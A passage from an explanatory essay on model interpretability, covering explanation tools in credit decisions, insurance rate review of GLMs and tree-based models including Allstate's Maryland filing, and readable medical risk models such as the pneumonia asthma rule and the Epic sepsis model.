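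LIME did much worse on complex models, but SHAP by direction did not. One LIME tool had 42% of its matches approved, so its reasons were less useful than random ones. LIME's linear approximations probably suit a logistic regression better than a large neural network. With SHAP by direction, matches were even less likely to be approved than on the logistic regression. FinRegLab concludes that the gap between good and bad tools is widest on complex models, where a lender is also least able to spot a bad explanation by reading the model.

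Even with the best tools, improving the four inputs they identified reversed at most 15% of refusals on the complex models, partly because no four of the 652 inputs have much effect on the decision. The tools do better on the matching test because people who match on four inputs tend to be similar on many related ones. The four inputs therefore describe the kind of applicant the model refuses fairly well, but they are a poor guide to what would have to change for the model to approve her.

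### How often the tools agreed

On the logistic regression, two SHAP tools that ranked by direction had an average of 2.4 of their four reasons for a given person in common. That is low for a model whose coefficients can be read directly. On the complex models, the average was 1.8. For pairs of LIME tools, the averages were 1.1 on the logistic regression and 0.3 on the complex models.

Blattner and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to inputs that record nearly the same thing, such as mortgage payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. They report that most of the disagreement between good tools disappears once they allow for these related inputs and for correlations. Their results from grouping inputs are less reassuring. Sorting the inputs into 14 types raised agreement between the SHAP tools on complex models only from 1.8 to 2.3. Sorting by type of loan raised it to 3.1, but that scheme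 has four categories, and with so few even the LIME tools agreed on 2.4.

Lenders group inputs before they write to applicants, usually under broad headings called reason codes. The researchers could not test this grouping because the credit bureau required them to hide some inputs' names from the vendors. They therefore evaluated the information used to write an adverse action notice, not the notice itself.

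The reasons also changed with the model. Only 30% of the reasons SHAP gave for a given person were the same for the XGBoost model and the larger neural network, although the two models were almost equally accurate. This may not be an error in SHAP, since the models could have learned different patterns. Two lenders could refuse an applicant based on the same records and give largely different lists of reasons, both accurate.

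### Reasons are not a route to approval

To test usability, the researchers went beyond what the law requires and asked vendors to find changes that would get each rejected applicant approved within a year.

For the logistic regression, the vendors proposed an average of eight changes per person, and 80% of the applicants would then have passed. For XGBoost, they proposed an average of 62 changes, and 36% would have passed. For the larger neural network, they proposed 137, and 27% would have passed. One vendor got 98% of applicants past the XGBoost model, but only by changing 235 inputs per person. Many of the proposed changes were also unrealistic. For the larger network, 43% were bigger than any the researchers had seen over twelve months in the data.

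The sample included people far above the 10% cut-off, which makes the task look harder than it would be for a typical applicant who narrowly missed approval. The sample less easily explains why, for about a third of applicants, the changes a vendor proposed shared no inputs with the reasons that vendor had given for the refusal, so someone who reads a refusal letter as advice may spend a year working on the wrong thing.

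### Fairer models without a culprit

Lenders have traditionally dealt with racial disparities by finding the inputs that contribute most to them and removing or adjusting those inputs. The study directly tested this method, which comes closer to fixing a fault than any other use of explanation. The researchers inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses, and compared Black and Hispanic applicants with non-Hispanic white applicants.

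Some tools were good at identifying the inputs behind a disparity, but removing those inputs seldom helped. On the XGBoost model, the better of two attempts reduced the disparity but made the model much less accurate, and the other lowered accuracy without reducing the disparity. Removal likely helps so little because a model with hundreds of correlated inputs can recover most of the information in a deleted input from the ones that remain.

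Three automated searches did better. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2022), a workshop paper from the same project, describes them. The first trained the model to maximise accuracy and minimise disparity together, and varied the weight on each to produce a range of models. The second combined this with adversarial debiasing, in which another model checks for disparities during training and feeds the result back. The third tried many combinations of inputs and settings without using race at all, and a separate team chose among the resulting models.

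With a cut-off of 20% predicted risk, the original XGBoost models approved about 56% of minority applicants and 78% of white applicants. The fairest alternatives from the three searches raised minority approvals by 10, 11 and 20 percentage points, and white approvals by 2, 0 and 8. But they also lowered AUC by roughly 0.025 and approved more people who later defaulted. The gains largely persisted in a second set of applicants with a higher share of minorities.

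The result has exceptions. One vendor reduced the disparity by removing inputs from its own model, with little loss of accuracy, although that model was less accurate to begin with. The researchers' models also had more disparity to remove because they had not gone through the fairness reviews that a lender's would. Still, comparing approval rates revealed the problem and a search reduced it, without anyone needing to know which inputs caused it.

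### What an explanation can guarantee

The disagreement in the FinRegLab study also occurs outside credit. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found that their explanations often conflicted. The data scientists surveyed for the paper often settled such conflicts by ad hoc rules, such as trusting a favourite method. A model's builder can also deliberately make its explanations misleading.

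Part of the difficulty is mathematical, so better software would not remove it. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) studied methods with two properties, both of which SHAP has. The shares assigned to the inputs always add up to the gap between the model's output and the baseline, and the shares for the sum of two models equal the sum of the shares for each. They proved that, for sufficiently flexible models, such methods can do no better than guessing at questions like whether a small increase in an input would raise the score.

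A model with one input shows why an input's share of a prediction doesn't reveal what a small change in that input would do. If an applicant's risk is 30% and the average is 10%, the input's share has to be 20 points, whether the risk curve is rising, falling or flat at her value. Changing the input slightly and rerunning the model would show the effect. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise recommend deciding on the exact question first, because querying the model repeatedly can then work better than an attribution.

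Günther and colleagues ask more generally what an explanation adds for someone who already knows her own score and what sort of model the lender uses. Many models of that sort would give her that score, and an explanation may rule some of them out. Günther and colleagues set a very low bar for calling an explanation informative. There need only be some chance that, on a random sample of other people, it rules out at least one pattern of predictions that her score alone had left open.

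SHAP explanations are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. A person's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for people who share at least one exact input value with her. A deep enough tree can isolate everyone else in tiny compartments that avoid those values, and give them any predictions without changing her explanation. If the tree's depth has a known limit, it eventually runs out of compartments and the explanation becomes informative. If the depth is unlimited, no finite number of explanations is enough.

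The same proof covers additive models, where SHAP might be expected to work best. For these models, SHAP gives the exact height of each curve at the applicant's own value, minus the curve's average. But if the curves can jump without limit, knowing their heights at one applicant's values doesn't help predict their heights at different values. So an additive model is transparent because a validator can see every curve in full, which an applicant can't do from her own contributions, however accurate they are.

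Lenders can still learn something from SHAP. Real models are finite, and the FinRegLab tests found that good SHAP tools identify inputs that similar refused applicants share. Günther and colleagues accept that explanations can be useful for exploring data and finding bugs. They also apply a strict standard, counting only what an explanation rules out with certainty, and leave probable conclusions to future work.

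The limit on depth helps little in practice, however. A collection of 300 trees, each four levels deep, is equivalent to one tree of up to 1,200 levels, and the proof's argument applies only to samples of around $2^{1200}$ people. A lender could do more by adding a guarantee about how the model behaves for cases close to the applicant's. For instance, if it could guarantee that a suggested change was the smallest one that would reverse the refusal, she would know that no smaller change would work. Lenders generally cannot guarantee this with the search software they use to find such changes.

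### What would overturn a refusal

A refused applicant may accept the decision and want to qualify next time, or she may think the lender got it wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) consider the second case in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. They judge a refusal by the lender's own standards and count it as mistaken if accurate records would not put the applicant's risk above the level the lender accepts, or if she would have repaid.

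Suppose the applicant learns that the same model would approve someone almost identical to her who has one more late payment. She can fairly object that similar people should get similar decisions, but this shows only that at least one of the two decisions is wrong, and it might be the other person's approval. Or suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances. If LIME fits the model closely enough, the model's estimate must be wrong for someone similar to her, though not necessarily for her. Even if it is wrong for her, the error may be too small to change her result. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for anchors, which are rules that nearly always lead to the same decision for people similar to the applicant.

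All of this assumes her intuition is sound, which it may not be. A lender can treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently for good legal reasons. A very high income can come with irregular earnings that make default more likely.

An error on a case similar to an applicant's is weak evidence that the model was wrong about her, since most models make some errors. The error is more useful to a developer or validator, who is trying to repair the model and can test it on the full range of similar cases.

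Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. The most direct is proof of a false entry in the applicant's record. If the model would approve her on the corrected record, the lender can defend the refusal only by doubting its own model. To make this case, she needs to see the data the lender used and have a way to run the model with other values. Glenn Rodríguez could see his data but had to improvise a way to test other values using other prisoners' forms.

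She may also have relevant evidence the model leaves out, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues show that, for ideal models, using additional information never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. In practice, the lender rarely has a model that includes the new fact, so she has to persuade a person that it matters.

The remaining kind of evidence is disagreement among models that the lender had no good reason to choose between. Developers make many arbitrary choices, including the random numbers that start training. Suppose the lender trains 100 equally good models, varying these choices, and 40 approve the applicant while 60 refuse her. Whatever the right answer is, at least 40 of the models are wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to tell applicants about such splits, and say that European data protection law arguably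 entitles people to all three kinds of evidence already.

A disagreement like this is weaker grounds for reversing a refusal than a false entry. It shows that the lender's process is unreliable for this applicant, but not that the refusal was wrong, so a fresh review by a person seems more fitting than automatic approval. A readable model would not remove the problem, because two fully readable scorecards can be equally accurate and still disagree about the same applicant.

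## What does insurance rate review show about checking a model by reading it?

American car and home insurers regularly file their prices with state insurance departments, whose examiners can ask how the insurers set them. A person can read most of the models behind these prices one factor at a time. Rate review is therefore a long-running test of whether people who did not build a model can check it by reading it.

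### A price made of factors

The standard pricing model is the generalised linear model, or GLM. An actuary chooses what to predict, such as the cost of claims per car, and fits a weighted sum of the driver's characteristics to past claims. The link function is usually the logarithm of the expected cost, $\mu$, which turns the sum into a product:

$$\log\mu=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_px_p\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\mu=e^{\beta_0}\times e^{\beta_1x_1}\times\dots\times e^{\beta_px_p}$$

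This is a simple additive model whose effects add on the logarithmic scale and multiply in dollars. The insurer can list each multiplier as a price factor. Here are some invented factors for six months of car insurance, with a base price of $500:

| Characteristic | Factors |
|---|---|
| Age | under 25: 1.60; 25 to 64: 1.00; 65 and over: 1.10 |
| Accidents in the past three years | none: 1.00; one: 1.30; two or more: 1.70 |
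| Location | rural: 0.90; suburban: 1.00; city: 1.25 |
| Distance driven | low: 0.90; average or high: 1.00 |

A 40-year-old driver with one accident, a city address and low mileage pays 500 × 1.00 × 1.30 × 1.25 × 0.90 = $731.25. An accident adds 30% to any customer's price, so an examiner needs to judge the accident factor only once. A home insurer can set prices the same way, using factors such as roof age and construction type.

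Suppose the estimate of 1.10 for older drivers has a 95% confidence interval from 0.95 to 1.27. It is then uncertain from the claims records whether older drivers cost more, and the examiner can ask why the insurer charges them 10% extra. She can also ask whether state law allows the factor, whether another factor already covers the same risk, and whether the insurer filed the number its model produced.

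### What examiners ask

In 2021 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) adopted a white paper on reviewing predictive models, which the NAIC (2025) reprinted in a manual for its own model reviewers. An appendix on generalized linear models lists the information an examiner may need, 79 items in all according to an NAIC presentation (2021). Each item has a level of importance. Examiners need level 1 information to begin a review, and generally request level 4 information only if they have serious concerns that the rates are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory.

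At level 1, the examiner asks what the model predicts, where the data came from, how well the predictions match later claims and how strong the evidence is for each factor. The NAIC advises questioning any factor with a p-value above 5%, meaning that an effect at least as large would turn up by chance more than one time in twenty if the factor made no difference. At level 2, the examiner asks for every coefficient needed to calculate the result for any real or hypothetical customer. At level 3, the examiner asks for a rational explanation of why each factor should raise or lower costs, though the insurer does not have to prove causation.

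A request for the variables that the insurer tested and rejected comes only at level 4, although it can expose a weakness that the final factor table doesn't show. The NAIC gives the example of an insurer that tests 1,000 similar variables and keeps the one with the lowest p-value, 0.001. Even if all 1,000 were useless, about one would be expected to have a p-value that low by chance.

Insurers have resisted some of these questions. NAMIC, a trade group for insurers, objected in *The State Rating Statutes and Constitutional Policymaking* that a draft of the white paper told regulators, without any basis in law, to require an intuitive or causal reason for every factor. Many state departments also lack their own actuary. They can ask the NAIC's staff to review a model, but the staff do not recommend approval or rejection, and do not separately analyse whether prices burden one group more than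 others.

### Without a factor table

GLMs were still the industry standard in 2021, according to another NAIC presentation (NAIC, 2021), but some insurers were already filing models made of many decision trees. The NAIC added an appendix for tree-based models in summer 2022 and one for additive models in spring 2023 (NAIC, 2024). Many of the review questions are the same as for GLMs, including those about data sources, missing values, the prediction target and rejected variables. *Appendix B-Trees* (NAIC, 2022) differs most from the GLM review at the point where an examiner would look at a GLM's coefficients.

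| Examiner's question | Evidence for a GLM | Evidence for a tree-based model |
|---|---|---|
| How does this input affect the prediction? | Its coefficient | A plot for every input, with reasons for any effect of concern |
| Is the effect well supported? | p-values and confidence intervals | Predicted and actual averages for the inputs of most interest |
| Can someone else reproduce a result? | The formula and all coefficients | Full documentation, demonstrated on 5 to 10 sample records |
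| Has the model fitted noise? | Tests of each factor, and results on separate data | Number and depth of trees, learning rate, and results on separate data |

A rational explanation for each effect moves from level 3 to level 1, together with the plots. The examiner can see the direction of an effect in a GLM immediately and ask for a reason if it looks odd, but with several hundred trees she first needs a post hoc explanation to find out what the effect is.

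One option is a partial dependence plot. To make one, the insurer sets an input to the same value for every customer in the data, averages the model's predictions and repeats this for other values. The NAIC warns that the calculation assumes the inputs are independent. A plot for age might therefore include 18-year-olds with thirty years of driving experience, much as some versions of SHAP score applicants who cannot exist. Because the plot shows an average, the line can also be flat when an input raises the price for half of customers and lowers it by as much for the other half.

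An examiner of a tree-based model can still find a badly chosen target, poor data or weak predictions. But she can no longer approve a variable's effect once and have that approval hold for every customer, and she sees each effect only through a plot that the insurer chose and produced. Regulators are still working out what else to ask. Twelve states, including Maryland, took part in a 2026 pilot of a common set of questions about insurers' AI, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026).

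### Allstate's 1,101-page table

In 2013 the car insurer Allstate asked Maryland to approve new prices. It had built a new risk model and concluded that it was charging nearly all of its roughly 93,000 customers in the state the wrong amount. It proposed a transitional step called Complementary Group Rating, which multiplied each customer's price by one more factor, instead of moving everyone straight to the new price. The factors ranged from 0.1066 to 9.3823 and filled a 1,101-page table.

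The regulator questioned Allstate about its models on a conference call in December 2013. In its written answer the following month, Allstate described how it calculated the factors. It grouped customers into "micro-segments" by territory, the gender and birth date of the oldest driver, and years with a previous insurer. For each segment it listed the current premium, the premium indicated by the new risk model, and the premium it had selected. It then worked backwards:

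$$\text{factor}=\frac{\text{selected premium}-\text{fixed expenses and other charges}}{\text{premium from the underlying plan}}$$

If the underlying plan gave $1,000, fixed expenses were $100 and Allstate wanted to charge $900, the factor was 0.80. Allstate then used the nearest factor on its list. So the table looked like part of a GLM, but its numbers were not estimates of risk. Allstate selected the premium through a process that took account of "policyholder disruption and business considerations". It also used retention models, which predict whether a customer will stay after a price change.

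Maryland rejected the plan in May 2014. Geoffrey Cabin, the official who wrote the denial letter, objected that Allstate was not limiting increases equally for customers with similar risk characteristics. Allstate says it withdrew the filing, and public records list it as "withdrawn", but a spokesperson for the regulator said the withdrawal came only after the denial.

Almost six years later, The Markup (2020), a news organisation that investigates technology, analysed the filing with Consumer Reports. Using prices for 92,792 policies, they found that customers fell into three groups. About 52.5% would have received no change or a discount of at most 0.5%, 45.5% an increase of up to about 5%, and 2% an increase of 9.5% to 20%. Everyone in the last group was already paying at least $1,883.97 for six months, more than twice the median.

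The accompanying news article by The Markup (2020) compares two 42-year-old women in Baltimore County. According to Allstate's risk model, each should have paid about $1,166 more. The woman paying $3,611 would have paid another $706, while the woman paying $1,885 would have paid another $86. Customers whom Allstate considered overcharged would have missed out on more than $10.5 million in discounts in the first six months.

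To find the rule behind the increases, the analysts trained a decision tree with at most three levels of questions on 80% of the policies. It sorted 99.69% of the rest into the right group. This figure overstates the tree's performance, because whether a price rises or falls follows almost automatically from whether the customer was paying too little or too much. The large increases are a better test, and the tree found 356 of the 366 in the test data while wrongly flagging only seven other policies. Men, people aged 41 to 62 and residents of areas that were at least 75% non-white were overrepresented among customers facing large increases.

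The tree is a post hoc explanation, and it was useful because the analysts could compare it with the actual price change for every policy. But it cannot show why Allstate's process treated big spenders differently. The Markup infers that Allstate was charging more to people it expected to tolerate higher prices, and current premium was an input to both retention models. But a limit on increases that Allstate imposed for some other reason could have produced a similar pattern. Allstate did not dispute the statistics, but called the reporting misleading because the plan never took effect.

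### What exposed the problem

The table's readable format did little to expose the problem. Anyone could look up a customer's factor and recalculate the price, but the table did not show why a factor was 0.80. Checking the inputs one at a time would not have helped much either. Allstate argued that Georgia's regulator should approve a later version of the scheme because the state had already accepted every variable in it. Louisiana's chief actuary, Rich Piazza, told The Markup that he was less concerned about the individual variables than about raising a customer's price on the grounds that she was unlikely to leave.

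Disclosure was more important. Once Allstate had listed the current, indicated and selected premiums side by side, an examiner could see that people who needed similar increases would not get them. The same three columns would have exposed the problem even if the risk model had been a neural network. Maryland law also kept the evidence available to outsiders. The Maryland Insurance Administration told insurers in *Bulletin 13-25* that filings and supporting information are open to the public as soon as they are filed, with no exception for confidential pricing rules. The Markup and Consumer Reports reviewed hundreds of Allstate filings and found customer-level prices only in this one, which included them because Maryland's regulators had asked for more than Allstate first provided.

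The regulator had rejected the plan years before the outside analysis, so the analysis did not catch the fault. It measured the effect, found a simple rule that reproduced it and showed which groups would have paid. It also gave the public information that was hard to find in the official record. When the reporter Aaron Sankin requested the denial letter, the state replied that it had no such document (correspondence in Sankin, 2019, *Allstate Rate Filing Decision Letters*).

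Disclosure works only if someone examines what the insurer files. In October 2014 Maryland banned price optimisation, which means varying prices for reasons other than risk, such as a customer's willingness to pay more. Its regulator knew that some insurers had already included it in their filings but did not know how many, according to Insurance Journal's *Maryland Insurers Using ‘Price Optimization’ Ordered to File Corrective Action Plan* (2014). New Mexico approved an Allstate filing without reviewing it and could not tell reporters whether it included a retention model. Piazza said insurers "just don't tell you unless you ask the right set of questions".

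For a review to catch a failure, regulators must also regard what they find as a fault. Arkansas allowed a retention model because state law bans only certain kinds of discrimination, such as by race. The Markup's *Newly Public Documents Allege Allstate Overcharged Loyal California Customers $1 Billion* (2022) reports that eighteen states and Washington, D.C., have declared price optimisation illegal. It also describes later allegations that Allstate used the practice in California.

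The Maryland case is only one example, and evidence from routine reviews is scarce. The NAIC keeps its staff's reports on filed models confidential, so outsiders cannot compare how many faults examiners find in GLMs and in tree-based models. A factor table may help an examiner notice a weak or implausible effect, but the public record does not show how often this happens.

### Neural networks that produce readable curves

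Some actuaries are trying to improve on the GLM's predictions while keeping a form that examiners can read. In *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, Laub, Pho and Wong (2025) propose an additive model in which a separate small neural network learns the curve for each input, and others learn the effects of selected pairs of inputs. Nobody can interpret the thousands of numbers inside such a network, but a chart shows everything it contributes to the price. With a logarithmic link, the height of each curve still converts into a price factor.

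Three constraints make the charts more useful to an insurer. One of these, sparsity, limits the number of charts. The developer first trains several models without pairs of inputs and keeps the inputs whose curves vary most across customers. The developer then tests pairs of the remaining inputs (45 pairs for ten inputs), keeps those that most improve predictions on separate data, and retrains all the chosen terms together. How many inputs and pairs to keep is a matter of judgement.

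Smoothness discourages sudden bends. For evenly spaced points a distance $h$ apart, training adds a penalty proportional to

$$\frac{1}{h^2}\sum_i\bigl|(s_{i+1}-s_i)-(s_i-s_{i-1})\bigr|$$

where $s_i$ is the curve's height at point $i$. If the heights at ages 40, 41 and 42 are 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14, the term for age 41 is zero. If the middle height is 0.30 instead, the term is 0.36. The model can still have a sharp bend, but only if the bend improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty.

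Monotonicity is a stricter requirement. For example, an insurer may require that a worse claims record never lowers the price. Laub and colleagues replace the neural network for such an input with a series of adjustable values joined by straight lines, and require each value to be at least as high as the one before. This constraint guarantees the direction of the effect, which a penalty would not.

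In Laub and colleagues' tests on synthetic and real insurance data, the model predicted better than traditional actuarial and leading machine learning methods in most cases. This suggests an insurer may not need an opaque model to improve on a GLM. But the tests measured predictive accuracy, not whether an actuary or examiner would find more faults.

The constraints could hide some faults. Laub and colleagues note that a rough curve can be a sign of unreliable data, and smoothing removes that sign. A curve that can only rise will also look sensible, even if the claims records contradict the insurer's assumption. An examiner could ask to see the curves before and after the constraints. The developer should already have some of the earlier curves, because the smoothness penalty applies only in the final round of training.

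Even a perfectly readable risk model would not have revealed Allstate's plan, because Allstate adjusted prices after running the risk model. To catch that kind of fault, an examiner has to compare the model's price with the price the customer would pay.

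## What errors have transparent medical risk models exposed, and what did they miss?

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, hoping to help doctors decide whom to admit to hospital and whom to send home with antibiotics. One model was a set of readable rules, including one that said patients with asthma were at lower risk. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The case has become a standard argument for models that people can read.

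### Why asthma looked protective

The researchers had records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 US hospitals with pneumonia in 1987 and 1988, about 11% of whom died. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the rule learner. One program generated rules such as "if the patient is under 23 and blood oxygen is above 47.5, predict low risk". A second program chose a subset of the rules, penalizing a low-risk prediction for a patient who died more heavily than the opposite mistake.

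The clinicians on the project wanted a death rate of about 1% or less in the low-risk group. With a penalty ratio of 30 to 1, the rules put 1,521 of 4,352 test patients in that group, and 15 of them died, so the rules were good enough to use by that measure.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a rule from an earlier project that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The paper's explanation is that hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Rich Caruana had worked on the earlier project, but this account dates from two decades later, and the project's 1995 and 1997 papers do not print the rule.

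The rule was therefore true of the records, but dangerous as a guide to admission. A model trained on such records estimates

$$P(\text{death}\mid x)=\sum_a P(a\mid x)\,P(\text{death}\mid x,a)$$

where $x$ is what the doctor knows about the patient on arrival and $a$ is the care the patient then receives. A doctor who is thinking of sending the patient home needs a different number, $P(\text{death}\mid x,\text{home})$. Suppose that 6% of patients with asthma die if they get intensive care and 25% die at home. If nearly all of them got intensive care, the model's estimate will be close to 6%, well below the average of 11%, and it will count them among the patients who can go home. Test records from the same hospitals will confirm the 6%.

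The researchers knew about this weakness in general. Ambrosino and colleagues warned that their data covered only inpatients. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, stated that they had to assume a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. The asthma rule identified a specific group for whom this assumption was false.

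### Why the researchers shelved the neural network

Caruana and colleagues report that neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. On the 14,199 inpatients, the lead was only about 0.02.

The larger gap, between logistic regression and the neural network, is a poor measure of the accuracy lost by using a readable model, though people often quote it that way. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reports it from a second dataset of 2,287 patients, used to predict death, severe complications or certain admissions to intensive care. Logistic regression scored 0.774 with all 1,601 training cases but 0.829 with only 800 of them, and the researchers suspected that their method of selecting variables caused the drop.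 The readable rules scored 0.851, not significantly different from the network's 0.863.

The team could have repaired the asthma problem in the network by retraining it without the asthma patients, deleting the asthma input, or labelling all those patients as deaths. But the researchers worried that the network might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get especially aggressive treatment, and the network might then recommend sending them home. The project went ahead only with models that people could read, such as logistic regression. That model had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but the researchers could correct it by changing one weight.

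Nobody showed that the network contained another dangerous pattern. Caruana and colleagues infer even the asthma effect from the fact that the rules had learned it. The researchers could have checked by switching the asthma input on and off for real patients and rerunning the network, then doing the same for each of the 46 inputs. This post hoc method would probably have caught the asthma effect. It would not have covered effects that appear only in combinations of inputs, and 46 inputs make 1,035 pairs, before counting larger combinations. The charts of an additive model show all of its effects, including any that depend on combinations.

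Reading the rules was not easy either. In the 1997 comparison, the rule-based models had between 90 and 427 rules each.

### What the additive model showed in 2015

Caruana and colleagues returned to the data on the 14,199 inpatients with an additive model made up of 46 charts for single inputs and 10 for pairs of inputs. They trained another additive model on a much larger hospital dataset to predict which patients would be readmitted within 30 days of discharge.

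| Model | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model, no pairs | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive model was also as accurate as the best neural networks of the 1990s, according to the AAAS conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*.

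The asthma chart again showed a lower risk for patients with asthma. Without retraining the model, an expert can remove this effect by setting the chart to zero, or can redraw the chart so that asthma raises the risk. But an expert who redraws it has to choose the new value from medical knowledge, because the records include no asthma patients who stayed at home. The edit also does not change related inputs, such as wheezing.

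The researchers already knew that asthma appeared to protect patients before they examined the model. They discovered that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to do the same. They suspected the same cause, since such patients may seek care sooner and get more of it, and recommended investigating both new effects before anyone used the model.

The original project caught the asthma effect but missed those of chest pain and chronic lung disease, although it had readable models and the same inputs. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025), a new analysis of the same records, estimates that a history of chest pain lowers the odds of death by more than 30%, asthma by 20% and chronic lung disease by 18%. Although the chest pain effect is larger, the asthma rule probably stood out because it so plainly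 contradicted what doctors believed. Readers are less likely to question an effect that seems plausible.

Some charts raised questions about the data. The heart-rate chart was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The database used zero for both normal and missing values, and 91% of patients had a zero. Cooper and colleagues had explained this in a note to a table in 1997, so anyone who read it could have known without the chart.

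The researchers were unsure how to interpret other charts. Risk jumped at age 67 and again at 86. The first jump might reflect retirement and a change of health insurance. The second might mean that doctors treat the very old differently, or it might be an accident of the sample. A drop in risk after age 100 was probably noise, since few patients were that old. A smoother kind of additive model missed much of this detail, and smoothing could hide similar detail from insurance examiners.

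The readmission model had 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 charts, too many for anyone to examine carefully, so Caruana and colleagues picked three patients and looked at the six charts that added most to each one's risk. The charts sensibly explained why two of the patients were likely to return, but the researchers reported no fault like the asthma effect. They could easily have missed a harmful chart that mattered to only a few patients.

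### Jumps at round numbers

Lengerich and colleagues used additive models to look for faults in medical care itself. Doctors often start a treatment when a measurement passes a round number. For instance, two common intensive care scoring systems set a threshold at 3.5 mg/dL of creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail.

Suppose the risk of death without treatment rises steadily with creatinine, and treatment holds it at 12%. If the untreated risk reaches 12% at a creatinine level of 2.5, doctors should start treatment at that level. If they wait until 3.5, patients between the two levels run an unnecessary risk, and the risk curve for all patients climbs above 12% and then drops suddenly at 3.5. If doctors follow the threshold only loosely, the curve has a hump instead of a sudden drop.

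To find sudden jumps automatically, the researchers took each step in a curve $f$ and made a second version, $\tilde f$, with a straight line in place of the step. They then compared how well the two versions fitted what happened to the patients:

$$T=\log P(Y\mid X,f)-\log P(Y\mid X,\tilde f)$$

$Y$ stands for the outcomes and $X$ for the patients' data. A large positive $T$ means the jump fits better than the line. The researchers retrained the model on 100 resampled versions of the data to see which jumps were stable. They identified humps as places where a curve turned from rising to falling.

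In the pneumonia records, risk rose abruptly when systolic blood pressure fell below 80. Patients with creatinine above 5, a sign of advanced kidney trouble, appeared safer than those with lower levels. In three datasets from one hospital's intensive care units, which together span about three decades, risk rose as blood sodium went above the healthy range but began to fall at 150 mEq/L. Patients with sodium above 155 were less likely to die than those at 145. In the newest dataset, risk from creatinine was highest between 3 and 5.

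The treatment records fit the explanation. Doctors gave more fluids and electrolytes at the sodium level where risk started to fall, and use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at creatinine levels of 3 and 6. Some of the harm also seems to have faded as care improved. Jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 shrank over the years, although the jump at 80 remained.

This is good evidence that treatment shapes the curves, but weaker evidence that earlier treatment would save lives, because patients on either side of a threshold may differ in ways the hospital did not record. Lengerich and colleagues accept that some jumps may come from sparse data and that only prospective studies can settle the cause. Whatever the cause, any accurate model of these records will predict lower risk for severe sodium excess than for moderate excess, and a hospital that used it to set priorities could withdraw care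 from the patients whom care was keeping alive.

A readable model shows such a pattern but doesn't explain it. In *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, Zapata Gonzalez (2026) points out that transparent models, like opaque ones, show correlations. The paper proposes drawing a diagram of causes, then fitting an additive model to each link so that a change in one factor carries through to the factors it affects. For pneumonia, the diagram would run from asthma to level of care to survival. Whoever drew it would have to know that level of care belongs there, and the 1980s records would still contain no asthma patients treated at home.

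### A sepsis alarm that missed two-thirds of cases

Hundreds of US hospitals have used the Epic Sepsis Model, which comes with Epic Systems' electronic records software. It calculates a score every 15 minutes to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan found an AUC of 0.63 when they checked the model on 38,455 hospital stays in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021).

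Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays but caught only 843 (33%) of the sepsis cases. Doctors had failed to give antibiotics promptly in just 183 of those 843 cases, so the alert seldom caught sepsis they had missed. Epic objected that the study left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. Tuning the alert threshold would change the number of alerts but not the AUC.

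The model was a penalised logistic regression. Like COMPAS, it was simple but secret. Publishing its weights would not have shown that its AUC at Michigan would be 0.63, because that depends on the hospital's patients and how its staff record their work. Wong and colleagues were able to measure the AUC without seeing the weights.

However, reading the model could have revealed part of the reason. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics, which doctors do when they already suspect an infection. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, found that the model did well when they counted scores from the whole hospital stay. Its AUC fell to 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to near chance with only those from before staff ordered a blood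 culture. A clinician with the list of inputs might have predicted this. The news outlet STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had revised the model to rely less on antibiotic orders.

Even a model that everyone can read must be tested at other hospitals to show how well it works there. *An interpretable XGBoost model for contrast-associated acute kidney injury* tests models that predict kidney damage in heart patients. At outside hospitals, a smaller model called Routine4 had a higher AUC than the full boosted-tree model, which improved little on a logistic regression using the same variables. The paper therefore advises against assuming that hospitals should prefer the full model.

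### Cost in place of need

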